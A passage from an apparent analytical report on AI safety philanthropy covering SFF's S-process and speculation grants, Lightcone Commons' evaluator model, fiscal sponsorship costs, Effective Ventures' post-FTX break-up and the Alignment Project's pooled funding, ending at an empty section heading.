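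His argument is plausible for a small group that expects to meet again every few months, but weaker when a funder has an innocent reason to hold back. Dustin Moskovitz gives through Lightcone Commons but gives far more through Coefficient, and Good Ventures is often happy to be the only funder of groups it fully supports. Zach thought SFF's evaluators gave this too little attention. A funder who takes Zach's advice will rank a good project low because someone else is likely to fund it, and from outside this looks the same as free-riding.

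### Speculation grants, from shortcut to gate

The S-process is slow. For the main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund took applications until 22 April, planned to announce its recommendations in September and expected to pay by the end of the year. A decision would therefore come about five months after the deadline, and payment up to eight months after it. At the illustrative loss of 3% a month, a grant would lose about 14% of its value in five months and 22% in eight. Someone who missed the deadline by a day would wait about 17 months for a decision if the next round kept the same dates.

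Speculation grants are meant to get money to grantees sooner. About 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget and can approve grants from it on their own, in principle within a week of the request. Their combined budget, all of it from Tallinn, was about $4 million when the programme began and about $20 million by early 2025.

A speculation grant counts towards whatever the later round recommends. If a speculator has given a group Y dollars and the round recommends Z, the group receives a further

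max(0, Z − Y).

A group that already has $50,000 gets another $70,000 if the round's recommendation is $120,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the group keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more. In 2025, seven organizations kept a total of about $590,000 beyond their recommended amounts. The largest excess, $150,000, went to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute.

The round also decides how much each speculator can give next time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* has a worked example. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and makes a $50,000 grant. The round's evaluators, excluding Alice if she is one of them, later judge that it did as much good as $33,000 spent at the value of the round's best dollar. Tallinn chooses how much to spend on replenishing the speculators' budgets, and in this example he pays three times the assessed value:

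$200,000 − $50,000 + (3 × $33,000) = $249,000.

Alice never receives this money herself, but she gains or loses influence, which gives her a reason to find projects the evaluators will admire. No dollar can score higher than the best dollar in the round, so with a multiplier of three, her budget grows only if the dollars in her grant are worth, on average, more than a third as much as that best dollar.

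A commenter on *SFF Speculation Grants as an Expedited Funding Source* worried that the scheme might reward very risky grants, such as one to a project with a 10% chance of looking excellent by the next round. The cap on scores mostly addresses that example, because a $50,000 grant can bring back at most $150,000 with a multiplier of three, and a 10% chance of that is worth only $15,000. But the formula has no separate penalty for harm, so a $50,000 grant to a project with a 40% chance of brilliant success and a 60% chance of doing damage could still bring back $60,000 on average.

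Speculation grants sped up only 18% of the 2025 money. Organizations had already received $6.15 million of the $34.33 million when SFF announced the results.

At first, an applicant in a hurry could fill in an extra form to request a speculation grant. SFF later treated every application as a request for one and guaranteed a place in the round only to applicants who received it. Evaluators can still add an application that no speculator has backed, but more than 95% of the applications they assessed in past rounds had a speculation grant.

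This requirement saves evaluators time, and it isn't very hard to meet, since an applicant needs only one supporter among about 40 speculators. But it gives speculators a second job, deciding who gets evaluated, that has little to do with urgent need. In 2025 about a quarter of the speculation grants on SFF's list were for $20,000 or less. The Future Society received $10,000 and then a recommendation for $336,000. For SecureBio, the amounts were $20,000 and $754,000. Grants that small wouldn't keep organizations of this size going for long, so they seem to serve mainly to get applicants evaluated. An applicant whom none of the speculators knows or understands may never reach the people who compare applications.

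Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure had earlier tried to shorten the round itself with Lightspeed Grants, which began in 2023. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* promised applicants an answer within 60 days, less than half the time SFF planned to take in 2026. Applicants could also ask for a faster "venture grant", which SFF's speculators could make from their existing budgets. The speculators' choices were then judged in the main round. Applicants could enter that round without a venture grant, and the organizers asked them to request one only if a quick answer would really help.

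### The 2026 round under strain

SFF evaluators had about 200 proposals to consider in 2026, up from about 120 in 2025. SFF had told them to expect 30 hours of work, but Zach took much longer, and Zvi says he has consistently exceeded the expected hours, sometimes several times over.

Evaluators had little time for each application. One early task was to spend an hour in total reading the top of every application and scoring their interest from 0 to 4. With 200 applications, that allows 18 seconds each. They also had to form an opinion on at least 50 proposals. Spending 30 hours on this alone would allow 36 minutes per proposal, but they also had to attend meetings and draw curves.

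Zach's post is the most detailed criticism of the process. The applications were so long that he thinks he never read one in full, and he says evaluators often worked from AI summaries. The software was buggy and sometimes deleted his notes. Most of his colleagues were new to the job, as he was, and had little training. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from year to year, and evaluators lacked information that professional grantmakers have.

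He was especially critical of the matching pledges that SFF introduced in 2025. These commit Tallinn to match what a group raises elsewhere, and about $9.7 million of that year's recommendations took this form. Evaluators had to account for the pledges in their curves, but in 2026 they got the details only at the end of the process, and Zach expected several had left the settings at their defaults.

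Applicants had to fill in a long form and wait five months. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier. Zach was comparing the form with those of other AI safety funders.

He was less critical of the grants themselves, which he thought probably achieved more than half of what a better system would with the same budget. He also believed SFF did substantial good. He was guessing about a round whose results Tallinn hadn't yet decided, but his estimate suggests that most of the possible gain lies in a better process. Even a 30% increase in value would matter far more than a 5% fee.

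Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp., the company that organizes the rounds, replied. He checked the software's edit log and found that one of Zach's notes had reverted to an older version and three had lost text, and he offered to restore them. The bug that had made the scoring task impossible to complete affected three proposals, and his team fixed it within a day. He said that evaluators did divide up the detailed work, that his company does interview users, and that it had kept the required workload the same as in 2025 apart from the extra skimming. He also pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May.

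These corrections make the account fairer, but they don't address the main complaint. The number of proposals rose by two thirds, while the process and the nominal hours stayed almost the same. Another evaluator from the round endorsed all of Zach's criticisms. Zvi called Zach's specific points valid but remained positive about SFF overall. Although Zvi already knew many of the applicants and had better AI tools than in earlier years, he still felt very short of time and thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

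Ethan defended the long form as a way to discourage careless applications, which would take attention from serious ones. This is reasonable up to a point. If 200 applicants each spend 20 hours on the form and their time is worth $50 an hour, the total cost is $200,000, less than 1% of what the 2025 round recommended. The delay probably costs much more. About $28 million of the 2025 money had not gone out when SFF announced the results, and if that money lost 3% of its value each month, a five-month wait would cost almost $4 million. Shorter rounds would therefore help more than a shorter form, though a shorter form might attract good projects that now don't apply.

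### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons uses the same curves as SFF but drops many of its requirements. Its evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, skip meetings and recommend groups that never applied. Applicants don't need a speculation grant, and matching pledges get no special treatment. The application form has four required sections.

The platform also shares applications between funders. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applicants to that fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the main round automatically. A fund can bring its own applications and staff to the platform and split the cost of grants it already wanted to make with other funders.

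A donor pays 5% on top of each grant, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluator whose advice the donor followed. The platform's share covers contracts, final checks and payments, including those to individuals and companies. Large donors get a discount. Habryka tells donors to allow about 10 hours if they plan to follow evaluators they don't know, and about 50 if they want to choose projects themselves. For a donor whose time is worth $500 an hour, the 40 hours saved are worth $20,000. The evaluator's 2% fee reaches $20,000 on donations of $1 million, so below that the time saved is worth more than the fee, if the evaluators' choices are as good as the donor's.

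Applications for the first round were due by 23 August 2026, and Habryka promised decisions by about 23 October. Later applications would get an answer around 23 January. A commenter pointed out that quarterly rounds with a two-month review would mean waits of two to five months. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed pool of applications, and that he hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks on average.

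Direct grantors can provide money sooner. They resemble speculators, but their default terms are tougher. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round gives the project nothing, the grantor's budget isn't repaid, though funders can choose to refund near misses or reward an outstanding choice. A direct grantor who wants to preserve their budget will therefore avoid projects that only they believe in. Habryka's eventual goal was for most successful applicants to receive some money this way within two weeks, but he limited the scheme in the first round.

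The tentative pledges for that round added up to about $24 million:

- Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave the same amount.
- Moskovitz offered about $5 million, with more to follow if the round went well.
- Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them.
- The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offered about $2 million each.
- Two smaller donors offered about $300,000 in total.

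Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million in grants, since funders could still withdraw. By 14 November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided. The decisions came at most about three weeks late and no more than 83 days after the deadline, faster than SFF's five months. That is a good result for new software and a new group of funders. Payment takes longer, because funders have two months to send the money after they commit. If a funder fails to pay, Lightcone bars them from future rounds.

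### Oversight of the evaluators and the organizer

The best argument for sharing evaluators is that donors can see them disagree. Habryka thinks a foundation's staff share a reputation, so they tend to present a united front to its funder. Evaluators who compete for funders' trust have more reason to point out each other's mistakes. Before committing any money, a donor on Lightcone Commons can read the evaluators' arguments, watch recordings of their debates and see which projects each would fund. This reduces D, Diamond's term for the cost of checking on the person one has delegated to.

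It works only if evaluators argue and donors read what they write. Lightcone doesn't require either, though Habryka expects silent evaluators to attract less money. Evaluators can also restrict who sees their reasoning. SFF's process is more structured, but it also has limits on openness. The evaluator who endorsed Zach's post said SFF had suggested not writing publicly about the issue that worried them most until SFF had settled its policy.

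The evaluators in Lightcone's first round were also less independent of each other than they might appear. Of the seven Habryka had confirmed at launch, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both came from MIRI, and Habryka and Caleb Parikh had both managed the Long-Term Future Fund. People with similar backgrounds may well argue in detail and still miss the same things. Donors can bring their own evaluators, but the new donors who need the platform most are unlikely to have any.

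Nobody can block another funder's grant. This protects unusual projects, and Habryka wants people with very different worldviews to be able to use the same platform. It also means one funder can support a harmful project even if all the others object. Other evaluators can at least raise objections before the money goes out, which doesn't happen with a quick regrant on Manifund. Lightcone can also refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then pay the project directly.

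If seven evaluators had each allocated an equal share of $20 million, the 2% fee would have earned each of them about $57,000. Habryka suggests a minimum of 60 to 80 hours for a first round, so the pay could exceed $700 an hour. The real figure may be lower, because some funders choose projects themselves or bring in evaluators they already employ. This may be a fair price for scarce judgement, and it gives busy people a reason to take part. But an evaluator earns nothing for telling a donor to keep the money until better projects appear, and little for assessing small grants. A $30,000 grant brings the evaluator $600, however long it takes to assess, and Habryka says that many of the most effective grants are small. A fixed fee for each round, perhaps with a bonus for grants that look good a few years later, would avoid both problems. SFF's speculators already have an incentive similar to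 the bonus, although their reward is a larger budget instead of cash.

Habryka has an unusual number of roles. He selects all the evaluators whom funders don't bring themselves, and is an evaluator himself. His staff give every application a star rating before evaluators read it. He can also remove a funder if the final negotiations reach an impasse. His organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, collects the platform fee and has been a large grantee itself. It was recommended $1.3 million in Tallinn's 2025 SFF round. SFF separates some of these powers, since its funders agree on the evaluators and a different company runs the rounds.

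Such overlaps don't necessarily lead to bad grants. The 2025 round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, whose president, Soares, was one of the six Main Track evaluators. Only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track, which suggests he didn't use his position to direct much money to his employer. It would still be better if someone other than Habryka chose the evaluators and if Lightcone published a rule about when evaluators must recuse themselves.

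Lightcone's fee waiver for the Long-Term Future Fund was worth $100,000 on a $2 million contribution if it covered the full 5% fee, and $60,000 if it covered only the platform's share. Habryka and Parikh still helped control funders' money while recommending grants as evaluators. Parikh also ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so the two funds connected with him accounted for about a sixth of the pledges.

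In later rounds, evaluators will be able to read what earlier evaluators wrote about a group, which should fix the lack of memory that Zach complained about. But applicants can't see these comments, so a mistaken comment could count against them for years without their knowing. SFF asks its evaluators to give some feedback to the organizations they assess, and Lightcone could do the same.

Evaluators' private work has sometimes also helped the public. After the 2024 and 2025 rounds, Zvi published long guides to the charities he had examined, which any small donor could use. He planned a third for 2026, but wrote that December in *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) that he hadn't found the time. He offered an update on Lightcone Commons and his top choices instead.

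## Fiscal sponsors and the break-up of Effective Ventures

Manifund and Lightcone Commons can pay a lone researcher because an established nonprofit backs each payment. A project that hires staff and runs for several years needs that legal backing continuously, and a fiscal sponsor can provide it for roughly 5% to 15% of the project's funding. Sharing a sponsor also exposes a project to the problems of the sponsor's other projects. That exposure became expensive at Effective Ventures, which hosted about a dozen projects when FTX collapsed in 2022.

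### Why donors prefer to pay a charity

US tax law makes it far easier to pay a public charity than anybody else. A public charity is usually a 501(c)(3) organization with a broad range of supporters, whereas a private foundation tends to depend on one family or company. Two common kinds of donor face strict rules when the recipient isn't a public charity:

- A donor-advised fund can't make grants to individuals. It can pay a company or an unregistered group for charitable work, but the charity that runs the account must then vet the recipient, sign a written agreement, collect reports on the spending and tell the tax authorities about it.
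- A private foundation has similar duties when it pays an organization that isn't a public charity. It can fund individuals to study or do research only under procedures that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has approved in advance.

A funder that breaks these rules owes a tax of 20% of the payment. Many funders avoid the risk by paying only public charities. Ashgro, a sponsor that specializes in AI safety, says in its *FAQs* that donor-advised funds and private foundations insist on this most often. Ashgro may see more demand if Anthropic's employees give through donor-advised funds, as expected.

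A sponsor needs the final say over how the money is spent, including the power to refuse a payment, and records showing that the spending served a charitable purpose. If it has promised to pass everything it receives to a named person, the IRS can treat a donation as a private gift to that person and refuse the donor's deduction. Part of the sponsor's fee pays for this oversight.

### Two ways to sponsor a project

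Under Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project is not a separate legal entity. Ashgro generally works this way, so a project becomes part of Ashgro and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Under Model C, the project has its own company or association, and the sponsor collects donations and makes grants to it.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the project | Part of the sponsor | Separate organization |
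| Employer of the staff | Sponsor | Project |
| Accounts and tax returns | Sponsor | Project files its own |
| Who answers a lawsuit over the project's work | Sponsor | Mainly the project |

Model C shields the sponsor and the project from most of each other's debts and legal disputes. But the project has to run its own payroll and accounts, which many founders want to hand over. Model C suits a group that already has a company, or a foreign nonprofit that wants American donations.

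### What sponsors charge

Two other sponsors in the field publish their terms. Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit that hosts a handful of outside teams, does so in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, and Rethink Priorities, a larger research organization, does so in *Special Projects*. The services they list, such as paying the project's staff, fit Model A.

| Sponsor | Usual fee | Main conditions |
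|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5% to 10% of project revenue | AI safety work, often small or temporary |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of programme spending | At least $100,000 a year, a start within six months and strong funding prospects |
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | Terms depend on the project's needs and size |

Ashgro charges a percentage of the money a project receives, while Convergence charges a percentage of the money a project spends. The difference is small over a project's life, but a project that raises two years of funding at once may owe Ashgro the whole fee in the first year, whereas it would pay Convergence gradually as it spends the money.

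Rethink Priorities charges more but provides more services. By the end of 2025, its team of five had completed 16 hiring rounds for sponsored projects, obtained 32 work visas and organized 20 events. Epoch AI and Apollo Research both started under its sponsorship and later left. Epoch's director credits the team with saving his staff hundreds of hours. Rethink Priorities chose that testimonial, but the claim is plausible because few new research groups know how to sponsor a visa.

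The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is a charity that does related work, mainly for university research groups. These groups already belong to a legal entity, but universities can be slow to hire people or buy things, so the charity does some of the hiring and buying for them.

Finding a sponsor with room may be harder than paying its fee. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, or one for every 13 inquiries, though some of the others presumably went elsewhere or never got funding. It was still inviting expressions of interest in May 2026. Convergence Analysis promises a yes or no within two weeks of an introductory call and warns that a refusal often reflects its own lack of capacity. Ashgro's terms date from July 2025, so a founder should ask whether it has room before counting on its lower fee.

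### When a separate charity becomes cheaper

A project with three staff and $400,000 a year in revenue would pay $28,000 a year to a sponsor that charges 7% of revenue. Ashgro would charge $20,000 to $40,000, and Rethink Priorities would charge at least $56,000 if its 14% applied to the whole sum.

The alternative is to form a charity. The IRS charges only $600 for a full application, so most of the cost is professional help and the founders' time. The other amounts below are assumptions, with staff time at $50 an hour:

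| Cost of a separate charity | Once | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, registration and IRS fee | $12,000 | |
| 120 hours of founders' time | $6,000 | |
| Bookkeeping, payroll and tax return | | $18,000 |
| Insurance and occasional legal advice | | $6,000 |
| Eight extra hours of administration a week | | $20,800 |
| Total | $18,000 | $44,800 |

Spread over three years, the set-up cost adds $6,000 a year, for a total of $50,800. The 7% sponsor is therefore about $23,000 a year cheaper. Leaving pays once the project's annual budget exceeds

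B = (A + S/n) / f,

where A is the yearly cost of running a charity, S is the cost of setting it up, n is the number of years over which the project spreads that cost, and f is the sponsor's fee. With these figures, the thresholds are:

| Sponsor's fee | Budget at which leaving pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1,016,000 |
| 7% | $726,000 |
| 10% | $508,000 |
| 14% | $363,000 |

A larger charity also has more payroll, more contracts and perhaps an audit, so a realistic threshold at 7% may be closer to $1 million. The 14% row is misleading for a project that would otherwise have to pay for the extra help with recruitment and visas.

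The time it takes to set up a new charity can matter more than either set of costs. If the IRS needs six months to approve the application and the project's funders will not pay before then, the delay would reduce the value of the first year's $400,000 by about $67,000, at the illustrative loss of 3% a month. That is more than two years of fees at 7%. IRS approval is backdated to the charity's founding if it files within 27 months, but a cautious funder may still wait for the approval letter. A founder in a hurry can join a sponsor first and apply for charitable status later. Some sponsors plan for this by offering fixed terms of 6 to 24 months, after which the project becomes independent.

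Groups that expect to raise $50,000 a year or less can use a shorter and cheaper IRS form. They are also too small for Convergence. If volunteers do the bookkeeping, a separate charity can make sense for them at a much smaller size than the table suggests.

### What a sponsor checks

Sponsors check that a project spends its money lawfully, pays its staff properly and files the right returns. They also enforce the limits on political activity that come with charitable status. An Ashgro project can study policy or publish non-partisan analysis, but it can't support a candidate for office and can do only limited lobbying. The Center for AI Policy could not have been an Ashgro project because of the limit on lobbying.

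Fiscal sponsors' oversight is separate from judging the quality of a project's research. Before accepting a project, Convergence considers its charitable purpose, its funding and its fit with Convergence's mission. The project then handles its own research, fundraising and team management. Rethink Priorities offers help with training managers and reviewing performance, but this is still organizational support.

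The fee gives a sponsor little reason to judge the quality of the research. A sponsor earns the same percentage whether the research is excellent or useless, and it loses income if it persuades a funder to stop. It therefore makes the grantee more accountable for how the money is spent but does very little to make it accountable for results. Donors shouldn't take a sponsor's name on a project as an endorsement of its scientific merit.

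### Effective Ventures before the crisis

Effective Ventures began in 2011 as a shared legal entity for Giving What We Can and the career advice group 80,000 Hours. It was first called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name that one of its projects later took. By November 2022 it consisted of a British charity and an American one, which together housed about a dozen projects with a combined budget of more than $100 million.

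Effective Ventures' management had not kept pace with its growth. Zachary Robinson became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, and his *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) describes the gaps. Neither charity had a chief executive before the crisis, so volunteer trustees made the decisions that affected every project. The group's only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the projects operating in Britain. The group had no rules for what to do if one project ran out of money or took risks that endangered the others.

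Robinson was describing problems he had been hired to fix, and he now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), so he isn't a neutral witness. But the Charity Commission, the British regulator, found similar weaknesses. According to its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the British charity had financial policies but didn't follow them, or review them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and new trustees didn't have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022.

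### FTX's collapse and the inquiry

FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Effective Ventures had received millions from them and was counting on more. Some projects had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid, so in effect they had used Effective Ventures' unallocated general funds.

Two trustees of the British charity also had roles on the donor's side. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill advised its Future Fund without pay. Both stepped back from decisions about FTX and later left the board.

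The British charity reported the problem to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022. At the time, it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX or related bodies. The trustees set this money aside and sought clearance from the National Crime Agency, because people can commit an offence by handling money they suspect comes from crime. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December and closed it 17 months later, on 22 May 2024.

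The inquiry concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, although it said the weak procedures had exposed the charity to risk. During the inquiry, the trustees reported a past safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, which added to the work.

The American law firm Mintz carried out a separate investigation for Effective Ventures. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. The investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000, not counting staff time. Robinson thinks the reforms would have cost less if Effective Ventures had hired lawyers and written better policies earlier, since outside lawyers charge more for urgent work.

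For months after the collapse, the boards of the two charities met for an hour twice a week. Every trustee serving on either board at the time of the collapse eventually left.

### The return of FTX's money

When a company goes bankrupt, the people handling its estate can sometimes demand back payments it made beforehand, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. Charities are vulnerable because a donor gets nothing of equal value in return for a gift.

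In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that the two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million of this, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. Effective Ventures said that all the money had come either from FTX originally or from donors who knew of the settlement and supported this use, and not from other donors' gifts to the projects.

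The settlement did not recover older FTX money. Commenters on the announcement said that about 90% of the total was paid in 2022 and the rest in 2018 and 2019. One thought that the earlier sums were too small to be worth a lawsuit, and that the estate would also be less willing to pursue most other charities, because its lead lawyers cost about $2,000 an hour.

If that is right, pooling money in one organization made a claim more attractive. Robinson gives a similar reason for the later break-up, which is that more people have a reason to sue an organization that holds more money and does more kinds of work. Separate charities might still have faced claims, because $26.8 million split equally among a dozen projects is about $2.2 million each, enough to pay for a good deal of legal work.

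### How one project's trouble reached the others

The lawyers' advice on public statements shows how shared liability works. In November and December 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval before saying anything in public about FTX. CEA or MacAskill might have wanted to explain what had happened, and many people in the effective altruism community wanted to hear from them. But a careless statement could have led to a claim against the legal entity that also housed projects with no interest in discussing FTX.

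Effective Ventures relaxed the policy in February 2023 and again later. Robinson thinks it was too strict and badly explained, and that it damaged trust, though he isn't sure that adopting it was a mistake. A single organization would have had an easier choice, because the people who gained from speaking would also have borne the risk.

Projects can share risk without sharing a donor. Suppose each of 12 projects has a 2% chance a year of causing a serious legal or financial crisis, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such crisis in the organization that houses them is

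1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%.

A project on its own would face only its own 2% risk. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of having a sponsor in one respect, because a good legal team can prevent some crises and contain others. But it also leaves out the fact that projects in one field often rely on the same donors, as they did with FTX, and this omission favors sponsors.

Projects under one sponsor can need different approaches to risk, which causes problems even in years without a crisis. One commenter on the settlement announcement pointed out that Giving What We Can and EA Funds must be cautious because they handle large amounts of other people's donations, while some of CEA's work creates legal risk. A single policy will be too strict for some projects or too loose for others. Caleb Parikh's complaint about making unusual grants through CEA is another example.

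A holding company avoids part of this problem by putting each business in its own subsidiary. Another commenter raised Alphabet, Google's parent company, as a model. The reply was that the legal protection would hold only if the subsidiaries were truly independent, and that a charity would then lose most of the benefit of centralizing its operations.

Donors can reduce their exposure by restricting a gift to a named project in writing. In some jurisdictions, the charity's creditors can't claim restricted gifts if the charity has kept its finances in order. The restrictions don't protect the project from lost staff time or a damaged reputation. Manifund, which also holds money for many projects, faced these risks after hiring Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister trading firm. Its chief executive wondered publicly whether the hire could force it to close, according to Protos' *FTX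 and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*.

### The cost of leaving

In late 2023 the trustees decided to release the projects and take on no new ones. Effective Ventures expected the break-up to take one to two years. Most projects wanted to leave, according to Robinson, and the Charity Commission hadn't asked for the break-up.

| Project | Announced it would leave | Outcome |
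|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | December 2023 | Independent by 31 August 2024, about 8 months later |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2023 | Independent in May 2025, about 17 months later |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | January 2024 | Still part of Effective Ventures two years later |

Each project had to replace the structure it was leaving. Giving What We Can (2024) set up charities in Britain and the United States and planned another in Canada. 80,000 Hours (2025) created a nonprofit company to run its services and a separate charity to handle donations and own its intellectual property. The two boards have seven members between them, one of whom sits on both.

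CEA had the hardest exit. It said in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that having its own operations staff and legal entities would serve its goals better. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to pay for the change, $990,000 to the American charity (Good Ventures, *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF USA, May 2024)*, 2024) and $460,000 to the British one (Open Philanthropy, *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF UK, May 2024)*, 2024). Together, the $1.45 million is close to the annual fee of a sponsor charging 7% of CEA's 2025 operating costs of $21.8 million.

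The continuing costs are larger. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Robinson and his chief of staff report that CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025. At the $200,000 per person assumed earlier, 16 people cost $3.2 million a year, or about 15% of operating costs. The team also handles recruitment, an Oxford office and the administration of EA Funds' grants, so its cost isn't directly comparable to a sponsor's fee. Still, it suggests that a large organization may not save money by leaving its sponsor. CEA was paying mainly for control and for protection from other projects' problems.

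The reorganization affected smaller projects in other ways. For example, the two-month pause at EA Funds in 2025 shifted some of the burden to applicants who had no say in the reorganization.

CEA was aiming for independence by the middle of 2026. A reader asked why it still needed to leave Effective Ventures if it and EA Funds were the only projects left. CEA replied that its new structure would need one chief executive instead of the two that Effective Ventures needed.

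Legal separation has not made these organizations fully independent. When 80,000 Hours announced its new boards in 2025, the members included the chief operating officers of CEA and Longview, a senior Open Philanthropy employee, and Effective Ventures' own general counsel, who was about to move to CEA. A lawsuit against one organization will no longer automatically put the others at risk, but a mistake that seems reasonable to everyone in this small group could still affect several of them.

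### Whether the field still needs sponsors

Robinson doesn't think the episode counts against fiscal sponsorship in general. Even during the crisis, some project leaders told him that joining Effective Ventures had been the right choice, and outside organizations kept asking to join. He thinks a new sponsor could do the job well but would be better off starting afresh than copying Effective Ventures.

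One commenter argued for a sponsor that only sponsors projects, with trustees chosen for their available time and administrative skill instead of their standing in effective altruism. Ashgro comes closest to this. Convergence and Rethink Priorities also run research programmes, so trouble in their research could affect the projects they host. But a sponsor that depends entirely on fees may be under more pressure to accept projects it can't look after, or may fail if too few of its projects raise money.

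In February 2024 the board of the Open Collective Foundation, an American sponsor of more than 600 mostly community groups, announced that the foundation would dissolve by the end of the year because its business model was unsustainable. The foundation stopped accepting donations in mid-March and ended employment through it in June. Groups had until 30 September to spend their remaining money or move it to another sponsor or charity.

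Effective Ventures' projects had far longer to leave than the foundation's groups, and the largest had grants to cover the move. A small AI safety project in the groups' position would lose its only way to receive tax-deductible gifts within about two weeks. It would then have roughly seven months to find another organization to hold its money. The IRS might take almost that long to approve a charity of the project's own.

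## The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund: company money through a separate administrator

A fiscal sponsor makes it lawful for a donor to support a project, but AI companies that fund safety research also have a conflict of interest, because some of that research examines their own products. If OpenAI picks the people who test its models, readers can't tell whether it chose them because they are rigorous or because they are friendly to the company. Two pooled funds put an administrator between AI companies and the researchers they pay. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project. An outside nonprofit first ran the AI Safety Fund, but the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own association, has run it since 2025.

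### Why a company might give up the choice

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI model has a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, a rigorous tester would report it 80% of the time and a friendly one 20% of the time. Neither reports flaws that aren't there. If p is the reader's starting estimate and d is the tester's chance of reporting a real flaw, the chance that the model is flawed despite a clean report is

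p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Who tested the model | Chance of reporting a real flaw | Reader's estimate of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| A rigorous tester | 80% | 17% |
| A friendly tester | 20% | 44% |
| Either one, equally likely | 50% | 33% |

A clean report from a friendly tester does little to convince readers. If they can't tell whether the company chose a friendly tester or a rigorous one, even a rigorous tester's report is much less convincing. A company with a sound model therefore has its own reason to let someone else choose the tester.

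This matters less for theoretical research. Readers don't have to trust the researcher in the same way, because anyone with the training can check a proof about how models learn. Companies could still distort the field by paying only for the theories they like. The Alignment Project supports a good deal of theory, while the AI Safety Fund pays mainly for tests of models like its donors' own, so the AI Safety Fund needs independence more.

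### From £15 million to £27 million

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on making AI systems follow human intent and stay under human control. In February 2026 it announced another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its partners fall into several types:

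| Type | Partners |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| AI and cloud companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations and research institutes | Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |
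| Philanthropic intermediaries | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, 21% of the total and almost half of the new money. In its announcement, AISI didn't give amounts for the other companies. Some of the support is in kind, and DIGIT reported at the launch that this included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare capacity. Researchers who rely on a developer's credits to study its models also depend on that developer for access.

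The Tactical Opportunities Fund already pools several donors' money, so there are two funds between its donors and the researchers. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer its grant. Researchers without an employer usually also need a host organization, so three organizations may handle OpenAI's money before it reaches such a researcher.

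AISI says that £27 million was available and that it awarded at least that much, which suggests that it took no fee. AISI's parent department funds it, so British taxpayers probably paid for the staff who ran the competition.

### More than 800 applications

Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with about 1,200 words to describe the problem, the planned work and the budget. AISI then invited the best applicants to apply in full.

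| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | More than 800 | |
| Invited to apply in full | 101 | About 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

The overall success rate was at most 7.5%. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The average award was about £450,000, though the cash portion is smaller if the total includes computing credits.

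The short first form saved applicants a lot of work. If it took 8 hours and a full application took 40, applicants spent about 10,400 hours in total, compared with 32,000 if all 800 had written full applications. At £40 an hour, the time saved was worth more than £860,000.

AISI scheduled only a week, 10 to 17 September, to assess the first forms. If each form took 15 minutes, 800 would take 200 hours, or a week's work for five people. The roughly 700 applicants who went no further got no individual feedback. Shortlisted applicants could work for four weeks with a Research Sponsor, an AISI specialist who helped them improve their research plan and budget.

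### When the money arrived

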